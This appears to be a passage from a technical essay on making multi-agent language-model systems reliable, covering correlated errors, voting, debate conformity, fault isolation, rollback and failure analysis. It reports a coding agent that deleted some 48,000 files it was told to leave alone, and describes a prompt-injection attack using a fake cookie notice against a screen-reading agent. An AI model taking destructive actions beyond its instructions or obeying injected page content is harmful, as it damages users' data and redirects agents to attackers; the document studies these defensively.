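
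The chance figures hold only if all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers try to make some wrong options attractive, so part of the agreement probably comes from the questions and would also appear among people. But a voter counts identical wrong answers the same way, whatever caused them.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had missed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines how often whole groups fail. On 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 developers all missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlations between every pair of models had predicted 2.3%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail together, for much the same reason that they could not determine the result of the searchers' vote.

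Seventeen problems are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few of them could also have faulty reference answers, which would make every model look wrong. But the pattern also appeared outside mathematics. All models failed together on 7.9% of programming tasks, which were marked by running the code, and on 12.7% of a set of science questions after Chen removed the answer options. Multiple-choice tests probably hide some shared failures, because in a large group at least one model will nearly always guess correctly.

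If all the models fail on the same 5.2% of problems, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 94.8% of the time. Choosing the right answer is usually the harder part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

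The 15 models averaged about 75%, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. If they had failed independently, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. Much of the difference arose because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Equal votes also let the weaker models outvote the stronger ones on questions that only the strongest could answer.

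### Programs written by coding agents

The best evidence for voting comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the same specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

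The programs did not fail independently. In a million tests, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible teams of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. Of the teams, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

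One bad program accounts for much of this improvement. It failed 10,469 tests, more than half of the total for all 48, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The other 47 failed an average of 173 tests each, and compared with that average, 131 is a much smaller improvement.

Most of the remaining failures seem to come from one shared mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing the same 419 tests. Any team with at least two of those 18 would then fail all 419. Such teams make up 31% of the total, so the average across all teams would be about 131 failures.

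The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the coding tools. No program written with OpenAI's Codex failed a test, so an operator who picked one of those would have done better than the average team. Voting protected users from one unusually bad program, but not from a mistake that many programs shared.

### How much of the gain survives

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, propose a measure of what shared failures cost. Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the theoretical gain from voting that a group actually achieves:

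effectiveness = (R_vote − R_mean) / (R_independent − R_mean)

R_vote is the measured reliability of the vote, R_mean is the average reliability of the members, and R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. An effectiveness of 1 means that shared failures did not reduce the vote's reliability, 0 means that the vote was no more reliable than the average member, and a negative value means that it was less reliable. For the three searchers with β = 0.5, the effectiveness is (0.943 − 0.900) / (0.972 − 0.900) ≈ 0.59.

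Nogueira and colleagues generated solutions to 224 programming problems with 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Groups of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.43, and groups of five had 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Most of the models were small or are now dated, but each problem had a precise specification and one correct behaviour, which should have made shared misunderstandings less likely than in ordinary work.

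The measure can mislead if an operator uses it alone to choose a group. The least correlated pair of models had the highest effectiveness, but pairs of strong models gave more reliable results because their members made fewer mistakes. The best pair scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that its stronger member, GPT-OSS, scored by itself.

A simple comparison shows when voting still pays. The vote beats the best available agent if

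R_mean + effectiveness × (R_independent − R_mean) > R_best

With three searchers that are each 0.90 reliable and an effectiveness of 0.43, the vote reaches a reliability of 0.931. Voting is worthwhile if the available searchers are about equally good, but if the operator can get a single searcher with a reliability of 0.95, using that one is better.

Voting is therefore most useful among agents of similar quality that fail on different requests. It also helps when the operator can't tell in advance which agent is best, because it limits the damage from a bad choice. It did this with the program that failed 10,469 tests. On Chen's data, a mixed group of models with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model when the members were equally good. But combining models rarely beat using the best single one unless something in the request indicated which model to trust.

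### Discussion makes agents more alike

Many agent teams discuss a question before they vote. Discussion lets the agents correct one another, but it also creates a new common cause of failure, because each agent's answer depends on what the others wrote.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of discussion. In each round, every model saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority.

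Before the discussion, at least one judge dissented in about two-thirds of the cases that the panel got wrong. By the third round, discussion had made every wrong verdict unanimous, removing the disagreement that an operator could have used to decide which cases a person should check.

Conformity explains less of this than the numbers suggest. Shu ran three further versions of the second round and measured how much of the rise in unanimity each one reproduced:

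| What the judges saw before answering again | Share of the rise reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with standard justifications | 69% |
| The other judges' real verdicts without reasons | 91.5% |

Most of the rise occurred when the judges simply took a second look, so they seem to make similar revisions as well as similar initial mistakes. The version with random verdicts provides the clearest evidence of conformity, because nearly 90% of the changes followed the majority even though it was meaningless.

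These figures describe the easier cases. Shu could follow only 291 of 600 programs through every round because some judges' replies contained no readable verdict. This happened far more often when the panel was divided. The judges were also mostly small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found that following others is not always harmful. They gave exam questions to five GPT-4o agents and studied the 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider alone, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

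The gains and losses nearly cancelled out for the group. Across all 4,900 questions, including those with no disagreement, the first vote was 76.2% accurate. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and to the same figure after a full exchange of reasons, which used 57% more tokens. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes earlier research that also found debate no more accurate than separate answers when both used the same method of combining answers.

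An agent is much more likely to be persuaded of an answer when more of its peers give it. In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the right answer. The agent was right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two and 89% with three. A single searcher that has read the page properly would therefore struggle to convince teammates that have not.

Agents can also be more likely to give in to a majority when they can't see their own earlier answers. Ni and Zou (2026) report in *Silent Dissent* that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in to a unanimous majority on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. In all the models they tested, some of the agents that gave in still represented their original premise in their internal activations. Agents' written answers can therefore agree more than their underlying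 calculations do.

A unanimous mistake is hard to repair afterwards. Shu cites a study in which a language model read whole debates and could overrule the majority, but only 43% of its reversals were correct. A classifier trained to intervene more cautiously got 81% right.

### Which differences help

If agents fail together because of shared causes, the obvious remedy is to make them less alike. The evidence that this helps varies a good deal with what the operator changes.

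| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Different models instead of one | Effectiveness of a three-way vote rises from 0.27 to 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Different programming languages | Effectiveness rises from 0.37 to 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| Different styles of prompt | Effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 0.44 (Nogueira and colleagues) |
| A test result in place of one judge's vote | Corrects 8 of 2,037 verdicts before discussion and none afterwards (Shu) |
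| Voting before discussion instead of after | 39.5% of verdicts are unanimous instead of 95.2% (Shu) |

Using different models has the strongest support. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, all 12 models gained more from voting with other models than with copies of themselves. If three searchers are each right 90% of the time, their majority would be wrong 8.1% of the time at an effectiveness of 0.27 and 6.8% of the time at 0.44. Even 6.8% is more than twice the 2.8% expected if their errors were independent.

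Models from different developers still share many of their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether the same statements were true. If two agents have failure rates q₁ and q₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both wrong) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

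By the formula, two searchers that each fail 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36 between their failures, are both wrong 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate searcher that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if the new searcher is wrong 15% of the time, the figure rises to 4.3%. An operator should therefore choose the second model for its accuracy first, and prefer a different model family when candidates are about equally accurate.

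Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no answer key. The operator asks each model separately about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models label both statements true, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models label only the false statement true, so it can't rule out shared errors.

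Changing the programming language helps less, and changing the prompt hardly at all. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the circle mistake appeared in all three languages because it was an error in geometry, not syntax. Developers can also easily make code look different without knowing whether it fails differently. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) used language models to rewrite up to 65% of the code in systems that keep several copies of a service in agreement. They confirmed that the new versions differed from the original and passed its tests, but they leave open whether different models produce code with independent faults. The rewriting also removed three known bugs that the prompts had not mentioned.

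Giving the agents different information is more promising in theory than the measurements can yet confirm. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model of Eckhardt and Lee to versions developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = q_A q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

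The covariance is small if different inputs are hard for each method, and negative if one method tends to succeed where the other fails. Three models that read the same misleading page face the same difficulty. A searcher that reads the company's annual report would not be misled by that page, and problems such as badly scanned tables would seldom affect the searchers on the web. Voting also cannot supply missing information. In the Colombian test, some of the questions that nearly every model missed concerned a document that the models did not have.

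The closest direct measurement comes from Shu, who ran a fifth of the available test cases on each program and replaced one judge's vote with the result. In the full set of 600 programs, this raised accuracy on the closest votes by 5.8 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 12.6. Timing had a larger effect. Replacing a vote before the judges' discussion changed eight verdicts, all for the better, but replacing one afterwards changed none because the judges already agreed so widely.

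There is therefore good evidence that voting before discussion preserves useful disagreement, but not that it makes the vote much more accurate. It takes no extra work, because the agents have to produce their first answers anyway. For the sales figure, the operator could have the searchers report separately, store their answers and, where the figures differ, check them against the source document. If the searchers then discuss the remaining cases, the voter should keep the original count, so that a later unanimous answer does not hide an earlier split.

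## Keeping a fault from spreading

Voting leaves some mistakes uncorrected, and attribution starts only after a run has failed. Fault isolation limits the damage a faulty component can do in the meantime.

An error usually spreads because a later agent treats an earlier agent's output as fact. In the sales example, the analyst never saw the page behind the $48 million figure, and the writer received only the 40% fall, which looked like a correct result. Each handover removes some of the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Huo and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands the user's instruction at the first step and builds on the mistake, unnoticed, until it enters an infinite loop.

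*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how errors spread by measuring how strongly each agent's output responds to errors in its input, then combining these responses along the path the messages take. In a simplified version, if each of three agents in a row passes on 80% of the errors it receives, about half (0.8³) get through all three.

Faults can also spread without false information. An agent stuck in a loop can use up the whole team's budget. Another can delete a file its teammates need, or pay a bill, before anyone notices that the run has gone wrong.

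### Checks at each handover

The most direct defence is to check every message before the next agent uses it. If messages have a required format, such as the one suggested earlier for sales figures, an ordinary program can return any incomplete message to its sender. A similar check would have kept the false "platform crisis" that Wu documented in a personal-assistant system from spreading. It would only have had to confirm that the saved file held news items and not a web server's error page.

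*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested two checks that rely on language models. Each test team ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and included one faulty agent. With the Challenger, every agent is told to dispute messages that look wrong. The Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Together, the two checks recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to the faulty agent. That figure is the best result from the two more vulnerable systems, with old models and planted errors, so it is weak evidence of the average benefit today.

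Checking the format is not enough, because in the same experiments, code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more harm than code with broken syntax. A checking agent can also miss an error if it shares the sender's misunderstanding or sees only the message, so the operator should require it to open the source. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents never did this on their own.

### Time and spending limits

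A limit stops an agent that has used a set amount of time, money, tokens or tool calls. It can end a loop even when no step reports an error.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested SagaLLM, which plans a whole task in advance and replans when something unexpected happens. On a scheduling task with permanently broken machines, SagaLLM replanned ten times, carried out 34,000 unnecessary undo actions and used 5 million tokens before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to repair the published code to run it, so their version may not behave exactly like the original.

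The whole run needs a limit, as does each agent, because retries multiply across layers. If the orchestrator tries a task three times, the agent tries each tool call three times, and the tool tries each request three times, one failing request can be sent 27 times.

A limit can stop an agent that is working slowly on a hard task as well as one that is stuck. It can also stop an agent between two linked actions, such as after a payment but before the booking. When an agent reaches a limit, the system should therefore stop the agent and run a recovery procedure.

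### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a component that has failed too often. For example, it might block the search tool after four failures in the last ten requests, wait a minute, and then allow one trial request. If the trial succeeds, normal service resumes. This keeps agents from wasting time on a broken tool and gives an overloaded tool time to recover.

Ordinary circuit breakers count timeouts and error messages, which silent failures don't produce. For agents, the breaker could count failed message checks instead. Even a weak detector can work fairly well here because the breaker combines several results. The warning signals described earlier caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of successful runs. If a broken search tool made every report wrong, a detector with those rates would flag at least four of ten reports 96% of the time. With a healthy searcher that is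 right 90% of the time, it would flag that many only 5% of the time.

These figures assume the warnings are independent, but an unusual topic could set off several at once. The breaker trips only after the first few wrong reports have gone through, so it mainly protects later runs.

### Separate resources and permissions

Each agent should have only the access its job requires. The searcher needs to read web pages but not send email, and the writer doesn't need to change the sales database. Separate workspaces and token budgets also keep agents from overwriting each other's files or using up each other's tokens. These limits apply even when a fault goes undetected.

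Barriers that keep a fault from spreading depend on software to enforce them. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test corrections on copies of some files without changing the originals. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the test area contained 614 folders that were actually links to the developer's working files. While clearing it, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. It also deleted the file contents and history stored in Git, the version-control system the developer would have needed for recovery. TechRadar's headline was *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

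The account comes from a Reddit post by the developer, not from an investigation by Anthropic or another organisation, and the post is no longer available. The details are therefore less certain than those of the incidents Wu documented.

Separate permissions would have contained this fault. If the agent had run under an account that could not change the original files, trying to delete them through the links would have produced only an "access denied" message. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not prevent the deletion. A backup outside the agent's reach would have made recovery easy. A time limit would probably not have helped, because the deletion took less than two minutes.

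### Restarting an agent or changing its model

A supervisor is a program that watches other components and restarts any that crash or stop responding. Supervisors are common in systems built on the actor model, which *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes as isolated components that communicate through messages. Because each component has its own state, the supervisor can restart one without disturbing the others. If a component keeps crashing, the supervisor stops restarting it and passes the problem to a higher level.

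The supervisor needs a message check or some other signal to act on a silent failure. Even then, restarting the agent may not help. It is likely to repeat its mistake if it reloads the same faulty memory entry, but starting with an empty memory may lose its record of what it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, warns that replaying actions after a restart can duplicate irreversible effects, such as payments.

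A second model provider can also serve as a backup. After a timeout or repeated errors, a program sends the request to that provider's model. This helps less if both providers depend on the same data centre or network, because one outage could then stop both.

Changing providers doesn't help with silent failures. The new model may also interpret the team's instructions differently or leave out a field that the next agent needs, so the operator should test the whole team with the backup before an outage. Switching in the middle of a task is riskier, because the new model needs an accurate record of the actions the old one has already taken.

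### A booking that fails after payment

Once an agent has acted on the outside world, stopping it is not enough. Suppose an agent arranges a trip for a client:

| Step | Action | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hotel room | The hotel confirms | Cancel for free |
| 2 | Buy a €600 flight | The airline charges the card, but its reply gets lost | Cancel for a €50 fee |
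| 3 | Rent a car | No company has a car | Nothing to undo |
| 4 | Email the itinerary to the client | Not yet done | Impossible once sent |

After step 2, the agent doesn't know whether it has bought the ticket. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three risky responses. If the agent buys the ticket again, the client may pay €1,200. If it assumes the purchase worked, the client may have no ticket. If it asks for a refund, it may receive money for a payment that never happened. Waiting avoids all three errors but leaves the trip unfinished.

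The safe way to retry is to attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies this purchase. If the airline has already processed a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of charging the card again. Ordinary software should create the key and store it with the exact request before the first attempt, because a language model asked to try again might choose a different flight or invent a new key. If the airline doesn't accept such keys, the program needs another way to check whether the purchase went through.

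In this example, the retry returns the original ticket, but the car rental then fails. The system can now use a saga, a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each one a compensating action C that undoes its effects. If step k + 1 fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The system cancels the flight, then the hotel, and never sends the itinerary. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The client gets back €550 of the €600, so the compensation does not fully restore the original state. The system should probably ask the client before cancelling, since many people would rather take a taxi than lose the trip.

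A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents' memory and progress. Restoring one from just before step 3 lets the agent look for another car without repeating the earlier bookings. But restoring one from before step 2 erases the agent's memory of buying the ticket and doesn't cancel the ticket, so the agent may buy another. The system therefore has to keep its record of outside actions when it restores a checkpoint.

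Some effects can't be undone. If a supplier starts work after receiving an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse the work. Trofimov and Novikov also describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, and the flight is non-refundable. The agent could have avoided this by getting both prices before booking either.

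Agents often can't tell which of these protections a tool offers. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. The standard labels can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they can't include an idempotency key or the action that would undo the call. Even these labels were missing from 26% of the tools. A tool may offer better protection than its labels suggest, so an operator should read the documentation for anything that spends money or deletes data.

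### Transactions for agents

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Several recent systems try to give agents something similar, but such systems are still unusual. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offered any form of rollback.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, place a small program called an adapter between the agent and each tool. The adapter treats actions differently depending on whether the system can undo or delay them:

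- Reversible actions, such as hotel reservations, take place immediately. If the task fails, Atomix undoes them in reverse order.
- Changes that can wait, such as writing a local file, take effect only when the task succeeds.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails, also wait until the task succeeds. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that the action is in a queue.

Before completing a task, Atomix also checks that no earlier unfinished work can still change the same resources, such as an order or booking that several agents share. In tests with four agents changing the same orders, an unprotected system made about five conflicting changes per run, while Atomix made none in 100 runs.

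The researchers then made 30% of tool calls fail during simulated customer-service tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished changes. Most alternatives did so on 0% to 7% of tasks. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task worked 16 times, however, so this test shows no real advantage over checkpoints.

The difference was much clearer for emails that agents should never have sent, because the task later failed or the system chose another plan. Each method faced 500 such cases:

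| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga, which undoes actions after a failure | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods also sent none, but each needed more custom code for the email tool. All the methods sent every email they were supposed to send.

These results depend heavily on the labels. If a developer marks an email as reversible, Atomix sends it at once. The prototype also runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every duplicate action after a crash. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both fail. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, a person has to sort out the result.

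RAC, the system from Perera and colleagues, is easier to add to existing agents but less strict. It records every tool call. When one fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes the earlier calls in reverse order. In the hardest test, the agent booked flights for three people and the third booking always failed, so RAC had to cancel the first two. It succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that recovery is not yet dependable.

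A likely weak point in RAC is its use of a language model to find the right undo action. If the model finds none, RAC assumes the original action had no lasting effects. That assumption is harmless for a command that prints text, but not for a payment. Developers can specify the undo actions themselves, and should do so for important tools.

### Separating planning from untrusted data

A web page can also contain instructions that an agent mistakes for orders from its user, which is known as prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, isolates the planner from such text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking:

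1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete plan, with alternatives for situations that may arise.
2. A second model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is or whether a login page is open.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and uses those answers to choose between its branches.

In CaMeL, the planner never sees the screen, so text on a web page can't add an action to the plan. If the plan for a sales brief contains no email step, no page can make the agent send an email. But a page can still supply the wrong sales figure, because separating the planner from the screen protects the plan but not the accuracy of the data.

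False data can also make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Checking the page's code stopped simple versions of this attack but missed a modified one. A second model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking harmless pages. The original CaMeL adds rules about which data each tool may receive, but such rules are hard to apply to a click at a point on the screen.

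The agent completes far fewer tasks with this protection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved 109 automatically scored tasks without CaMeL. With CaMeL, it solved 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The true loss is probably smaller than the drop from 109 to 31, because even an unprotected agent might fail some of the same tasks on a second try. The five-attempt result is optimistic for real use, since somebody has to recognise the successful attempt and undo whatever the failed ones did.

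Foerster and colleagues also report that CaMeL raised the share of all tasks solved by UI-TARS, a smaller agent, from 24.4% to 29%. But the protected version had up to three attempts. On its first attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 automatically scored tasks, compared with about 60 without protection.

CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. An average plan had 41 tool calls and almost as many branches, about half of which a given run never used. This overhead may be reasonable for an agent that handles money or private data on unfamiliar websites, but it is harder to justify for one that works only with trusted files.

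### How the layout of a team affects the spread

A team's layout determines which agents receive an error and whether any of them can correct it. In the 2024 experiments with one faulty agent, Huang and colleagues compared three layouts. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees others that can discuss the work.

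Factors other than layout may explain part of this difference. Only two systems represented each layout, and one linear and one flat system worked only on programming, the task on which faulty agents did the most damage. The hierarchical teams also had several agents working on the same question, so the agent in charge could compare their answers. This redundancy may have contributed as much to their advantage as the hierarchy did.

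*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models central checking much the same way as the series formula with corrections. If three agents each do a different part of a task and are independently wrong 10% of the time, the task fails 27% of the time without checks and 14% of the time if a central agent corrects half the errors.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared agent layouts across six sets of tasks and up to nine models. In the independent layout, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised layout, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. The independent layout amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for the centralised layout.

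Those figures don't mean that the teams failed 17.2 or 4.4 times as often as a single agent. A single agent already failed 53% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces and estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The success rates show a much smaller difference:

| Layout | Average success | Failures compared with one agent | Error amplification in traces | Extra turns |
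|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Decentralised, where agents debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid, with an orchestrator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

The third column is calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues report a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. By either measure, an orchestrator prevents some of the harm of dividing the work, but on average the team does no better than one agent. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams. All the layouts had the same total computing budget, so each independent agent had less to work with, which may explain part of the independent agents' poor results.

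The traces suggest that the orchestrator caught some mistakes. Agents left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases in the centralised layout and 24.1% in the independent one. The benefit depended strongly on the task. Centralised teams raised success on financial research from 35% to 63%, because the agents could study different sources in parallel. They lowered success from 57% to 28% on a planning game in which each step depended on the last.

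Later work complicates the case for a central agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly when messages passed through a hub or when most agents were connected, and more slowly in decentralised teams. This fits the earlier results if the important difference is whether the hub checks messages or only relays them, since a hub that relays a false figure sends it to every agent at once.

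The model in *From Local Errors to System Failures* predicts that, even in the same layout, how far an error spreads depends on where it enters and which agent's output the user reads. An operator can test the effect of the entry point by planting the half-year sales figure first in the searcher's message and then in the orchestrator's, and comparing how often it reaches the finished brief.

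## Deciding where redundancy is worth its cost

Few operators can afford extra agents, voters and checkers for every component. To choose which components should have them, an engineer can start from each component and work forward to the effects of its failure, or start from the system's failure and work backward to its causes.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers call the forward method failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out the classic version. The engineer lists the ways each part can fail and traces each one's effects on the part itself, on the next level up and on the whole system. Each failure mode then gets a severity, from minor to catastrophic, based on its worst potential consequence. A short version for the business-brief team might look like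 this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the next agent | Effect on the user | Warning | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Omits "full-year" from the task | Searcher may report any period | Wrong growth rate | None | Critical |
| Searcher | Takes a half-year figure for the full year | Analyst computes a fall of 40% | Reads that sales collapsed | None | Critical |
| Search tool | Times out | Searcher has no page | Brief arrives late | Error message | Minor |
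| Analyst | Divides by the wrong year's sales | Writer receives 20%, not 25% | Wrong growth rate | Recalculation differs | Marginal |
| Writer | Turns a rise into a fall | None | Reads the opposite of the truth | Text contradicts the figure | Critical |

The search tool may fail more often than any agent, but a timeout is easy to see and a retry uses few resources. The failures in the first two rows deserve more attention because nothing warns the operator when they occur. Adding an estimate of how often each failure occurs turns the table into a criticality analysis, which ranks failures by both severity and probability.

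The 1980 standard explicitly excludes software and, according to Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), was withdrawn in 1998. Its table still works for agents, though the list of failure modes will never be complete. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes AI-FMEA, a version that adds communication failures between agents and failures that start in data, models, tools and human organisations.

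Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA differently, to sort the warnings from a running system. They tested an early-stage audit system on 220 runs with artificial accounting documents. Fixed rules rated each warning's severity and sent 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. This saved a lot of reading, but it depends on the rules ranking warnings correctly and can't help with errors that produce no distinctive warning. In these tests, the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

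### Fault trees

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains that an engineer builds a fault tree by starting with an unwanted event and working backward to the combinations of causes that would produce it. An OR gate means any one of its inputs is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

For the original pipeline, the tree is a single OR gate:

wrong brief = planner wrong OR searcher wrong OR analyst wrong OR writer wrong

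Every agent is therefore a single point of failure. Three searchers and a voter replace "searcher wrong" with a longer branch:

wrong sales figure = voter fails OR shared cause OR (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

A, B and C stand for separate mistakes by the three searchers. Each item in the list is a minimal cut set, a set of events that together cause the failure but wouldn't if any one of them were removed. In the earlier example, where half of the searchers' failures were shared, the shared cause adds 5 percentage points to the probability of failure, and the three pairs together add only about 0.75.

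FMEA can easily miss a shared cause because it usually considers one failure at a time. A fault tree can also miss one if the engineer forgets to include it.

### Birnbaum's importance measure

Once the structure is clear, the engineer can calculate how much each component matters. The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure in 1969, which Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines in several equivalent ways. If R is the system's reliability and rᵢ is the reliability of component i, then

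I(i) = ∂R/∂rᵢ = R(if i always works) − R(if i never works)

This is also the probability that i is critical, meaning that the system works if i works and fails if i fails. In a series system, i is critical when all the other components work, so I(i) = R/rᵢ. For the searcher, that is 0.83/0.90 = 0.92.

| Agent | Reliability | Birnbaum importance | Gain if the agent were perfect | Pipeline with three copies of the agent |
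|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.838 |
| Searcher | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.896 |
| Analyst | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.845 |
| Writer | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.044 | 0.867 |

The last column uses the majority formula, which assumes that mistakes are independent and the voter is perfect. Tripling the searcher raises the pipeline's reliability from 0.83 to about 0.90, while tripling the planner raises it only to 0.84.

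The importance values alone differ much less, ranging only from 0.84 to 0.92, because Birnbaum's measure does not depend on the component's own reliability. The planner matters almost as much as the searcher but has little room to improve, so the operator has to multiply each component's importance by the expected change in its reliability. Tripling the searcher adds 0.92 × 0.072 = 0.066 to system reliability, and tripling the planner adds 0.84 × 0.0097 = 0.008.

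The ranking changes after each improvement. With three searchers, the writer becomes the weakest part of the pipeline, and a perfect writer would add another 0.047. Voting on paragraphs is hard, so the next step would probably be to give the writer a better model or check its text against the analyst's figure.

Rausand warns that the derivative cannot be used when failures are dependent, because R then depends on more than the components' separate reliabilities. The operator can still compare R when the component is working with R when it is not, as long as the model of the system includes the shared causes of failure.

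### Other uses for the same money

Running three searchers instead of one adds two searcher calls to every brief. For the same money, the operator could run one searcher on a model that costs three times as much, or add a checker that costs as much as two searcher calls.

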